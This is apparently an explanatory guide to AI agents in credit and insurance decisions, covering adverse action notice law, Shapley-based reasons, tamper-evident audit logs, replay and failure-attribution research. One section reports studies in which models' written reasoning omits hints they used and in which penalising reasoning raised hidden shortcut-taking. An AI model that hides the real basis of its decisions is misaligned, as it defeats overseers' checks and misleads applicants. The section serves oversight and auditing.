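The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a different notice when a lender refuses someone partly because of a credit report. The lender must disclose the credit score it used and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The CFPB does not accept these factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons, because they explain the score rather than the decision. A lender that approves a loan on worse terms because of a report must instead send a "risk-based pricing" notice, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

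Insurance applicants have less protection than credit applicants because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not apply to them, which leaves the Fair Credit Reporting Act and state law. The FTC explains that an adverse action in insurance underwriting includes a denial, a cancellation or a higher charge. An insurer must send an adverse action notice even if the credit report played only a minor part in the decision. FindLaw's *Consumer Reports* gives the example of a driver with a past bankruptcy who has to pay more mainly because of limited driving experience.

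But Ronald Isaac, an FTC staff member, wrote in an informal letter that the Act does not require insurers to give specific reasons in this notice or to identify which item in the report counted against the person. The applicant learns of the right to a free copy of the file and has to work out the reasons alone. Many states, however, require car and home insurers that use credit information to give the main reasons.

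Maple Street Market may not receive even the federal notice, because an agent that wrongly compared all 8,000 square feet with the guidebook's limit would have relied on property records, not on anyone's credit report. Unless state law requires a reason, the insurer could just reply that the shop is outside its guidelines.

### Which CFPB circulars stand in 2026

The CFPB issued two circulars on algorithmic credit decisions, and neither is in force. Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (CFPB, 2022), stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2023) stated that a lender using AI may not pick reasons from a sample checklist when none of them accurately describes the case.

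The CFPB withdrew both documents on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of others, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons, mainly that it wanted to reduce compliance burdens and was cutting back enforcement, and did not identify any error in these two. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, still lists both as withdrawn. The CFPB's *Recent updates* shows no replacement among its 2026 entries, though the list may not include every circular.

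The withdrawal had a limited effect because circulars never bound lenders. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes them as statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. Regulation B still requires accurate and specific reasons. Its appendix also states that checking the closest reason on a sample form is not enough if the lender did not use that factor. This was much of the point of the 2023 circular. The July 2026 amendments mainly concerned discrimination rules, not notices.

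Lenders did lose one useful piece of advice from the 2022 circular. In a footnote, the CFPB pointed out that methods for explaining a complex model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check those approximations. That remains sensible whether or not the agency enforces it. State regulators and applicants can still sue over inaccurate notices, and the Massachusetts attorney general made such an allegation against Earnest. The CFPB has also kept some interest in notices. Its *Annual Performance Report FY25* says the agency was checking them as part of its work on banks that close or refuse accounts unfairly.

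### What a European applicant can ask for

European applicants have broader rights, but only if they are individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. When a lender makes such a decision in order to enter into a contract, or with the person's consent, the person can have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and have inaccurate personal data corrected. The lender normally has a month to respond.

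In its February 2025 judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the check worked, but Dun & Bradstreet objected that the details were trade secrets.

The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. If the firm claims that information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much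 the customer may see.

If the bakery's owner were a sole trader in Vienna, that suggestion would fit the case well. The lender would have to work out which facts would have led to approval, and the oven is one of them. But these rights cover automated decisions, so a lender whose officer seriously reconsiders each file could argue that they don't apply. The SCHUFA ruling makes that argument harder to sustain when the officer mostly follows the agent.

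Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes that gap by giving people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a firm bases a harmful decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for consumer credit and for life and health insurance, even if a person makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. It also depends on the rules for classifying high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those rules start to apply in December 2027.

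### Reasons from a scorecard

With a scorecard, an analyst can calculate the reasons from the points. The CFPB accepts two methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

| Factor | Applicant | Just passed | Shortfall | All applicants | Shortfall |
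|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of credit limits | 130 | 145 | 15 | 170 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 150 | 168 | 18 | 172 | 22 |
| Missed payments | 160 | 150 | None | 165 | 5 |
| Recent applications for credit | 140 | 140 | None | 148 | 8 |
| Total | 580 | 603 | | 655 | |

The main reason for the refusal is the length of the credit history under one method and the use of credit limits under the other. Both are accurate answers to different questions. The comparison with people who barely passed is probably more useful to someone who plans to apply again, because it shows where the applicant fell short of those who got the loan.

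### Reasons from a machine-learning model

In a machine-learning model the factors interact, so there are no separate points to compare. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns together. Here it assigns each factor a share of the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average.

Suppose a model uses only two factors, and this applicant has a high card balance and a short credit history.

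| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| High balance only | 14% |
| Short history only | 12% |
| Both | 26% |

The effect of the balance depends on when it enters the calculation. It adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes after the history. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

balance = ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (26 − 12) = 9

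history = ½ × (12 − 10) + ½ × (26 − 14) = 7

Together they account for the full 16-point difference between the average risk and this applicant's risk. The balance has the larger value, so the lender would list it first.

More factors produce many more combinations. The default model in Tiwari's CredWise uses 18 factors, which gives 262,144 combinations, so analysts use software called SHAP that avoids calculating every one. SHAP also has to fill in values for the factors treated as unknown, usually with values from other applicants. A different comparison group can therefore change the reasons, as it did with the scorecard.

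A Shapley value does not show what would have changed the decision. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 13 percent, this applicant would have got the loan with an average balance, which would have lowered the risk to 12 percent. An average credit history would have lowered the risk only to 14 percent. The Shapley values of 9 and 7 don't show that only the change in balance would have been enough.

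A Shapley value is also only as informative as the factor it belongs to. CredWise's factors include the loan's interest rate and its "sub-grade", which Lending Club set from its own assessment of the borrower's risk. If the sub-grade had the largest Shapley value, the applicant would learn only that the lender had already judged them risky.

### Why neither method explains an agent

Nearly every number the bakery's agent uses in its calculations is a judgment of this kind. If an analyst applied either method to the ratio, they would find that debt service was as expected and cash flow was low, so the reason given would be "insufficient cash flow". Either method would treat the $23,000 as a fact, even though the agent produced it by deciding which payments would recur.

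Assigning a value to each payment would not solve the problem. Wages, rent and flour reduce the bakery's cash flow much more than the oven does, so they would get larger values. The oven matters because the agent put it in the wrong category, and a method that measures the size of each factor's effect cannot detect that. It also cannot assign weight to a document the agent never opened.

It helps to separate three things that people often call "the reason".

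| | For the bakery | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The reason the agent writes | "Insufficient cash flow" | Compare it with the calculation |
| The computation that produced the decision | 23,000 / 20,000 = 1.15, below 1.25 | Repeat the arithmetic |
| The fact that would have changed the decision | The bakery will not buy an oven next year | Correct the figure and recalculate, which gives 1.35 |

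A written reason is faithful if it matches the computation. The bakery's letter is faithful, but it leaves out the oven, so the owner cannot see the error from it. The letter probably complies with Regulation B, since cash flow was the factor considered and the lender does not have to explain how it arrived at the figure. But the CFPB's 2022 circular cites a 1970s Senate report that says one purpose of giving reasons is to let applicants correct a lender's mistake, which the bakery's owner could not do with this letter.

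Also, the computation is easy to see only because the policy has an explicit ratio. Nobody can see directly why the language model classed the oven as a regular cost at step 4. If an officer asked the agent afterward, it might answer that bakeries replace equipment often, but that answer would also be generated text and might not describe what caused the classification.

### When written reasoning leaves out the cause

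Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender might hope to use that text to explain a decision. Golec and AlabdulJalil, who reviewed 60 papers on language models in credit risk, list such reasoning as one way to make a model explainable. They also found that explainability had received little attention. Only two of the 22 earlier surveys they compared covered it, and neither dealt with language models in credit risk.

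Experiments outside lending suggest that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent, though both models are now old. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more honest.

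Training can make the problem worse. In October 2026 Google described, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a training run in which it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

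A lender is unlikely to train its own model, but an agent vendor might. If the vendor penalized every memo that mentioned the applicant's neighborhood during training, the memos might stop mentioning neighborhoods while the decisions still depended on them. The lender would then lose its best warning sign. It would be safer to remove the neighborhood from the data and keep testing with paired files.

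Written reasoning can still be useful, and someone should investigate when a memo mentions a suspicious factor. But a factor's absence from the memo doesn't prove that it played no part in the decision.

A lender can test the reasons it gives applicants. It could take 50 refusals that cite only cash flow, raise the cash flow in each file well above the minimum, and run the agent again. If the agent then approves 44, something else was enough to cause a refusal in the other six, and the letters should have said so. Each file needs several runs, because some answers change by chance. The lender can also use ordinary code to select the reason from the policy rule that the application failed, and use the language model only for the wording. The stated reason will then match the computation, but the figures used may still be wrong.

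### A contest procedure that works

The bakery's owner can correct the agent's figures only after seeing them. Before refusing the application, the lender could send the owner a short list of the large payments that appear only once in the statements.

| Payment | Amount | How the agent counted it | Do you expect to pay this again next year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen supplier, March | $4,000 | Yearly cost | |
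| Insurance premium, June | $2,400 | Yearly cost | |
| Van repair, September | $1,500 | Yearly cost | |

The owner could answer in two minutes. The lender should ask instead of guessing, because a payment like the insurance premium can appear only once in twelve months and still be certain to recur. Regulation B already allows a lender that needs more information to ask the applicant by phone or send a written notice that gives a reasonable time to reply. If the owner doesn't answer the phone call, the lender must still send the written notice or its decision within 30 days of receiving the application.

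Applicants have a reason to call every cost a one-off, so the lender should ask for evidence it can check, such as the invoice for the oven or the previous year's statements. It could accept the owner's word for small amounts and require documents only when the answer would change the result. The list should not reveal how the lender detects fraud, but showing what the agent read from the owner's bank statements would not do that.

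Once the owner has corrected a figure, the lender has to make a new decision. Asking the same agent whether it is sure is a poor way to do this, because a language model may accept a confident applicant's false claim or repeat its own mistake. It is better for ordinary code to recalculate the ratio from the corrected figure and for an officer who did not handle the original refusal to read the documents without seeing the agent's recommendation. The correction also has to stay in the file, or the agent may reread the statements and put the $4,000 back.

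If the lender has already sent the refusal, the letter should include the same list, the ratio and the shortfall, which was $2,000 for the bakery. It should also name a person to contact and give a deadline for the new decision. The lender should reuse the credit report, because another inquiry could lower the owner's score.

US federal law gives the bakery no general right to make the lender reconsider, so the procedure depends on the lender being willing to offer it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the owner dispute an error in a credit bureau's file, but the owner's file is correct and never included any information about the oven.

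A lender has reasons to offer applicants a way to contest refusals anyway. Each successful contest would give it a sound loan and reveal a mistake that its officers and tests had missed. But it should not wait for complaints. Cigna expected 5 percent of patients to appeal. If the agent wrongly refused 100 businesses and the same share contested, the other 95 would still have no loan. Owners with an accountant would probably contest more often than those without one. After each successful contest, the lender should reopen similar refusals itself, as it would after a random check.

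### Whether agents can give clearer reasons than scores

People who favor agents argue that they can explain a decision better than a score can. A scorecard's reasons are short labels, and the applicant may not see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the connection is unclear. An agent could instead write:

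"We counted the $4,000 you paid a kitchen supplier in March as a yearly cost. Without it, you would have met our minimum. Please tell us if this was a one-time purchase."

A scorecard could not produce that letter because it does not use the bank statement. An agent could also write the letter in the owner's first language and answer questions about it.

A scorecard's reasons follow from its points, so an analyst can recompute them years later, but an agent may word the same refusal differently each time. Applicants may also trust a fluent letter too readily. Green found the same problem with explanations given to reviewers. A bakery owner who receives two polished paragraphs about cash flow and the risks of the trade might conclude that a careful person had examined the accounts, and decide not to contest the refusal.

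The letter about the oven is better because it gives a specific payment, how the agent counted it and how that affected the result. Ordinary code can take all three from the agent's recorded figures, and the language model can put them into clear English. In CredWise, Tiwari likewise keeps the prediction, the Shapley values, the policy passages and the generated text separate so that a reviewer can see where each came from. An agent that writes its reasons without linking them to the recorded figures could easily give the bakery a letter that is clearer than a scorecard's but less accurate.

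No published trial seems to have tested whether applicants find more errors with one kind of letter than the other. A lender could run one cheaply by sending half of its refused applicants the usual reasons and the other half the list of figures, then counting how many in each group find a real mistake.

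## Keeping records and tracing an error to its source

Suppose the bakery's owner tells the lender that the oven was a one-time purchase. The lender can correct the file in minutes. But to learn why the agent made the mistake, and which other businesses it refused for the same reason, the lender needs records from the day of the decision.

### What to store

An audit trail should let someone rebuild a decision after the prompt, the policy and perhaps the model have changed.

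| Record | For the bakery |
|---|---|
| Versions | The language model and its settings, the prompt, the credit policy and the code of each tool |
| Approvals | Who allowed this version into use, when and for which loans |
| Documents as received | The application, bank statements and tax return |
| Input to each step | The text the model received at step 4 |
| Tool calls and results | The request for the owner's credit score, the answer and the time |
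| Intermediate figures | The label on each payment, the cash flow and the ratio |
| Human actions | Which documents the officer opened, for how long, and what the officer decided |
| Notice | The letter as mailed, with its date |

The lender should keep the documents as well as the figures the agent took from them. The $4,000 figure is accurate, but only the bank statement shows that the money went to a kitchen supplier. The lender should also keep the data the agent received from outside sources, because a credit bureau or property register may return different data a month later. For Maple Street Market, the insurer would need the property record showing 8,000 square feet, the description of the premises and the guidebook in force that day.

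The input to each step is easy to overlook, but recording it can help trace an error. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three AI systems, recording what each component received as well as what it produced. A language model that could search the full records and was given the right answer to each task found the decisive step in 30 percent of the runs. Without the inputs, it found the step in 19 percent. At step 4 of the bakery's run, for example, the output might read only "$4,000, yearly cost", while the input would show whether the model received the words "kitchen supplier" or a line that a tool had cut short.

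Records about the system matter as much as records about each applicant's file. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank needs to know which model and prompt produced the recommendation and who had approved them, but that information is scattered across software logs, configuration files and emails.

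The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the bank's existing software record each event, such as a new model version or a changed prompt. The storage layer puts the events in order in a log that makes later edits visible. In the use layer, an auditor filters the log by model or date and checks that nobody has altered it. Managers' approvals and exceptions go into the same log, each with a name, a reason and any conditions. An auditor could see, for example, that the manager had approved the bakery's agent only for loans of up to $100,000.

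Ojewale and colleagues also built a small working version. When a model is in use, it records a coded fingerprint of each request and answer, with an optional short preview of the text. This protects privacy, but nobody could find a detail such as the oven in that log. A lender would also need to store the full documents separately and let fewer people open them, which the design allows.

Chaturvedi and colleagues sort accountability measures into four layers: the model, the application built on it, human review, and governance. They found that logging is mature but that no standard format exists for recording how a system produced a particular output. Their framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, but they acknowledge that an agent may complete an action before any review, so the records must attach to actions rather than to text. The bakery's log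 would need an entry each time the agent requested a document or pulled a credit report, recording the permission it used.

The audit trail is weakest at the model developer. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a deployer can usually require the developer to announce changes only through a contract or regulation. If the developer replaces the model without changing its name, the lender's log will show the same version before and after.

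### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who fears blame might edit the log after a complaint arrives. A lender can detect such edits with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function whose fingerprints are usually written as 64 characters.

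The software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Part of the bakery's log might look like this, with invented four-character fingerprints.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oven, $4,000: yearly cost | Start | 7c1e |
| 2 | Cash flow: $23,000 | 7c1e | a904 |
| 3 | Officer declines, 10:42 | a904 | 3fd2 |

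To check the log, an auditor recomputes every fingerprint from the first entry onward. If someone has changed entry 1 to "one-off purchase", its recomputed fingerprint will not match the recorded 7c1e. The person could replace 7c1e with the new fingerprint, but then entry 2 would fail the check, because its fingerprint depends on 7c1e.

Someone who controls the whole log can still recompute every fingerprint after the change, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that passes the check. To prevent this, the lender can send the latest fingerprint each day to an outside auditor or a timestamping service. A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or reveal an event that the software never recorded.

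### How long to keep the records

American and European law set minimum periods, but for different records.

| Rule | Applies to | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Consumer applications | 25 months after the notice |
| Regulation B | Businesses with revenue of $1 million or less | 12 months after the notice |
| Regulation B | Larger businesses | 60 days, or 12 months if the business asks in writing for reasons or for the lender to keep the records |
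| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | No period, but the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Six months for the logs they control, unless other law provides otherwise |

Under Regulation B, a lender must keep the application, the notice and any recorded information it used to evaluate the applicant. The agent's label on the oven payment probably counts, but whether the prompt and the model version do is less clear. The AI Act's retention periods will not apply until its high-risk rules do, in December 2027. European banks must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. For American insurers, retention periods vary by state.

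These minimums are short compared with the time it can take to discover a mistake. The lender could delete the bakery's file after a year, but an applicant generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The four years for which Earnest agreed to keep its underwriting records are a more useful guide.

But keeping records longer exposes more people to leaks and misuse. The bakery's statements show what it pays each employee and may name customers who never applied for anything. European data protection law requires firms to hold only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Ojewale and colleagues recommend, where possible, recording facts about a text instead of the text itself. They also warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, which is a risk when the log shows how long each officer spent on a file.

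A lender could keep the payment labels, payees and amounts for five years but delete the full statements sooner. It could then still find other cases of a known error, but it might not have the data to find a fault nobody has thought of yet. The lender has to either keep the full statements for longer or accept that it may be unable to trace some errors.

Deleting a document must not break the chain of fingerprints, so the lender can keep documents in a separate store and put only their fingerprints in the log. But a fingerprint protects a short value poorly. Anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 551 possible FICO scores from 300 to 850 and see which one matched the owner's. To prevent this, the lender can add a long random number to the score before computing the fingerprint, then delete that number along with the file.

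### Why a log does not show the cause

A log shows the order of events, but that order doesn't establish what caused an error. If someone changed the agent's prompt on Monday and the agent refused a bakery's application on Tuesday, the new prompt may be the cause, or the agent may have been misreading information about ovens for months. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer-service agents, gives the same warning about instructions that change around the time of a failure.

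The step that appears to have caused an error may not be its source. For example, an agent might decline a loan at step 11 because it misread information about an oven at step 4. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when something goes wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

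### Replaying the bakery loan

Replay means running a recorded decision again, unchanged or with one step altered. To test whether step 4 caused the refusal, an investigator loads the stored record up to that step and changes the oven's label from "yearly cost" to "one-off purchase". The agent then carries out the remaining steps, with stand-ins replacing its tools as in testing. The cash flow at step 5 becomes $27,000, the ratio at step 9 becomes 1.35, and the agent approves the loan.

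The investigator can do the same at other steps.

| Step | Recorded result | Replacement | Decision | Was the recorded result wrong, given what the step received? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Sort the payments | Oven is a yearly cost | Oven is a one-off purchase | Approve | Yes |
| 5. Add up the cash flow | $23,000 | $27,000 | Approve | No |
| 7. Request the credit score | 710 | 730 | Decline | No |
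| 9. Compute the ratio | 1.15 | 1.35 | Approve | No |

Three of the four replacements lead to an approval, so a changed decision does not by itself identify the source. Steps 5 and 9 were correct given the figures they received and only passed the mistake along. The source is the step that turned correct information into a wrong result, and only step 4 did so.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a way to test a step without supplying the right answer. The agent redoes the step many times with nothing changed, and the investigator counts how often the outcome differs. Redoing step 3 makes the agent redo step 4 as well, so step 3 can seem important when it isn't. Shah therefore picks the latest step where redoing it still changes the outcome. If the agent had sometimes sorted the oven correctly, and so refused the bakery in only 17 of 20 runs, this method could point to step 4.

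But if the agent misreads the oven every time, redoing step 4 repeats the mistake, and no step seems to matter. The mistakes in MortarBench tended to recur, so a lender would do better to have an officer supply the right answer than to have the agent redo the step.

### Why one replay is not enough

Because an agent's results vary, it might approve the loan by luck in a single rerun. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) therefore run the agent five times from the corrected step and five times from the same step with its original result, then calculate the difference between the two success rates.

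If three of five corrected runs approve the bakery's loan and one of five uncorrected runs does, the gap could easily be chance. A gap at least that large in favor of the correction would occur about one time in four even if the correction made no difference. With 20 runs of each kind and the same approval rates, 12 approvals against 4, it would occur about one time in 90. The gap would be much clearer for the oven, because the remaining steps are mostly arithmetic. If all five corrected runs approved the loan and none of the uncorrected ones did, a gap that large would occur by chance only one time in 252.

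The rest of the replay must also match the original. Canale and Soulis first rerun every recorded action and check that each tool returns exactly the same response as before. If a stand-in for the credit bureau returned a newer score, the investigator would be testing a different file from the one the agent assessed.

### Two faults in one file

Two mistakes in the same file can mislead an investigator who corrects one at a time. The next table shows two variations on the bakery example, each with a true cash flow of $27,000.

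| One-off purchases wrongly counted as yearly costs | Neither corrected | Only the first corrected | Only the second corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 oven and $3,000 legal fee | 1.00, decline | 1.20, decline | 1.15, decline | 1.35, approve |
| $1,500 mixer and $1,500 sign | 1.20, decline | 1.28, approve | 1.28, approve | 1.35, approve |

Correcting only the oven mistake or only the legal fee mistake doesn't change the outcome, so neither seems to matter. The mixer and sign mistakes each seem fully responsible, because correcting either one is enough to change the outcome.

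A simple remedy is to correct everything that looks wrong, confirm that the agent approves the loan, and then put the mistakes back one at a time. The agent refuses the loan if either the oven mistake or the legal fee mistake is put back, so each alone is enough to cause a refusal. It still approves the loan if only the mixer mistake or only the sign mistake is put back, which shows that the refusal required both.

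Shah instead divides the responsibility with Shapley values, the method lenders use to divide a score among its factors. In a test on artificial data, Shah planted a failure that occurred only when two particular steps out of three both went wrong. The method assigned those two steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third a value near zero. That is reassuring, but Shah knew the right answer in advance and the test had only three steps.

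### When the model has gone

The vendor may have retired the model by the time the bakery complains. If the lender kept the intermediate figures, it can still do much of the replay, because ordinary code can recompute the cash flow and the ratio from the corrected label. But the lender can no longer test how often the old model misread ovens or which wording in the prompt contributed to the error, since rerunning the file on the new model would show only what the new model does.

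A contract could require the vendor to keep old models available for as long as the lender keeps its records, though a small vendor that rents its model from a developer may be unable to promise this. A lender could instead use a model whose files it can store and run itself. Shah found that such a model reproduced its output exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

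### Finding which component to fix

Once the lender knows that the mistake occurred at step 4, it still has to work out what to repair, because the model, the prompt or the tool that reads the statements could be at fault. The system in *CARE* changes each of these separately where it can. For example, the lender could rerun step 4 twenty times under each condition.

| What the lender changes | Runs that treat the oven as a one-off purchase |
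|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A newer model | 1 of 20 |
| A clearer prompt | 2 of 20 |
| The complete line from the statement | 19 of 20 |

In this invented case, the tool had cut off the end of each payment description. A lender that saw only "wrong label at step 4" might have retrained the model or lengthened the prompt, and the tool would have kept cutting off descriptions. The *CARE* system also allows the answers "several causes" and "unknown", which is sensible because an investigator who must name one cause will sometimes name the wrong one.

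### Research on automatic error attribution

An officer can investigate one complaint by hand, but a lender with hundreds of corrected files would want software to suggest where each run went wrong. This task is called error attribution or failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test built from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the exact step in 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

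Researchers improved on this in 2026. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has one model turn the log into a map of which steps relied on which, and another follow the map backward from the failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks the points where one step uses the result of another. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to trace failures, while *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks recent models to do it. All four used Who&When, whose short logs average nine steps and long logs 29.

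| | Short logs: agent | Short logs: exact step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Su and colleagues | 62.2% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 29.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The best methods now find the exact step in a little over half of the short logs and about a third of the long ones. The 82.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 should be read with caution, because the percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues used only 28 long logs. When Bakish and colleagues gave the same model the long logs one step at a time, it named the right agent in 58.6 percent of them. The 35.7 percent for the exact step corresponds to 10 of the 28 logs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 54 percent.

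How a lender writes its logs may matter as much as the model that reads them. Bakish and colleagues found that just grouping consecutive steps from the same agent raised the share of exact steps that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, found in the short logs from 20.6 to 48.4 percent. The newer Claude Opus 5 improved much less, from 46.4 to 48.8 percent.

Guo and colleagues' method suits the bakery's case well because it distinguishes a step that misuses good information from one that accurately repeats a bad figure. It found the exact step at fault in 80.9 percent of runs in one large set of planted errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers made such sets by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping the runs that then failed. Real failures are probably harder to trace because they can have several causes. Even with planted errors, accuracy fell to 56.1 percent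 when a run had more than seven agent steps, and the bakery's run has twelve.

A tool that traces errors to their source can also score well by guessing from a step's position. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step as the source would be right 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing tests. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone. A lender testing such a tool should measure this improvement too.

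Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by judging a diagnosis on whether it repairs the run. Their test simulates an online retailer's back office, where agents have to apply the current refund policy, ignore an outdated one and deduct earlier payments. A model reads a failed run (66 steps on average) and replaces one action. Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points over a rerun with the original action, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. One model that was among the best at diagnosing finished runs was the weakest of five at stepping in during a run, so a lender should test agents separately for each task.

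People also disagree about which step caused a failure. When experts independently marked the runs for Chen and colleagues, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several defensible answers for the same failure.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the source of an error is defined. Who&When defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later checker if its job was to catch the mistake. If the bakery's lender had a second agent reread the statements and it missed the oven, Who&When's rule would blame step 4, while Chen and colleagues' rule would blame the second agent. A lender has reason to record both mistakes because it may need to fix both.

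None of these tests used loan or insurance files. At the reported accuracy, software can suggest where an officer should look first, and replay can then confirm or reject the suggestion. The software's output would be a poor basis for deciding which vendor or employee must pay.

### Stopping the agent and switching to a fallback

A lender should limit further harm while it is still investigating. If replaying the case has confirmed that the agent misjudged a one-off purchase, such as an oven, the lender can hold only the refusals that might change once such purchases are treated correctly, and let the agent continue with the rest. If the cause is still unknown, it is safer to hold every refusal, and approvals too if the fault could affect them.

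Returning to an earlier version of the agent helps only if that version sorted ovens correctly. The lender can check this by replaying the affected files through it. Otherwise, people have to take over the underwriting. A lender with 5,000 applications a year receives about 20 each working day. If full underwriting takes two hours a file, that is 40 hours of work a day, or nearly six officers working seven hours each. A lender with only two officers would finish seven files a day and add 13 to its backlog, and Regulation B's 30-day deadline would still apply.

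A fallback that has been written down but never tried may fail when the lender needs it. Running one ordinary day each quarter without the agent would show how many files the staff can handle.

### Finding every file with the same fault

If the lender kept the label on each payment, ordinary code can search its past refusals. Let F be the cash flow the agent used, M the policy minimum, and u the total of large payments that appear only once but that the agent counted as yearly costs. The mistake could have caused the refusal if

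F < M ≤ F + u

For the bakery, F is $23,000, M is $25,000 and u is at least $4,000, so the search would find it. The search would also find businesses that pay a yearly insurance premium, which does recur, so an officer has to read each result.

Suppose the agent has been in use for three years and has refused 4,500 of 15,000 applications. The search finds 420 possible cases, and officers confirm that 300 were mistakes.

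| What the lender kept | Files to read | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Payment labels and bank statements | 420 | 140 hours |
| Bank statements and memos | 4,500 | 1,500 hours |
| Memos only | None that would help | The lender cannot find the mistakes |

If the lender had deleted everything after 12 months, it could have found only about 100 of the 300 businesses. An insurer could run a similar search for shops like Maple Street Market by listing every refusal in which the agent compared the whole leased area with the limit for groceries.

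A fault in a vendor's product can affect many lenders. If 40 lenders of this size used the same agent, it would wrongly refuse 4,000 businesses a year. Each lender would see only its own share, and the first to discover the fault might not know which other lenders used the agent. The vendor does know, so lenders should ask for a contract that requires it to tell every customer about a confirmed fault and supply the search that finds it.

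### Reopening, compensating and reporting

The lender should first decide each reopened file on the facts it had when it made the original decision, because a two-year delay in finding the mistake should not count against the business. Whether to lend now is a separate decision, since the bakery may have closed, found another lender or taken on more debt. The letter to the owner should admit the mistake and offer a quick new decision, and the lender should not make a new credit inquiry unless the owner wants to proceed.

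Some owners will have lost money because of the mistake. If the bakery borrowed the $80,000 elsewhere at 14 percent instead of 9, it would pay about $200 more each month, or about $12,000 over five years. The lender could refund the difference or refinance the loan at 9 percent. Losses from a canceled expansion are much harder to estimate. The bakery probably has no legal claim to any of this, so the lender would have to decide what it owes.

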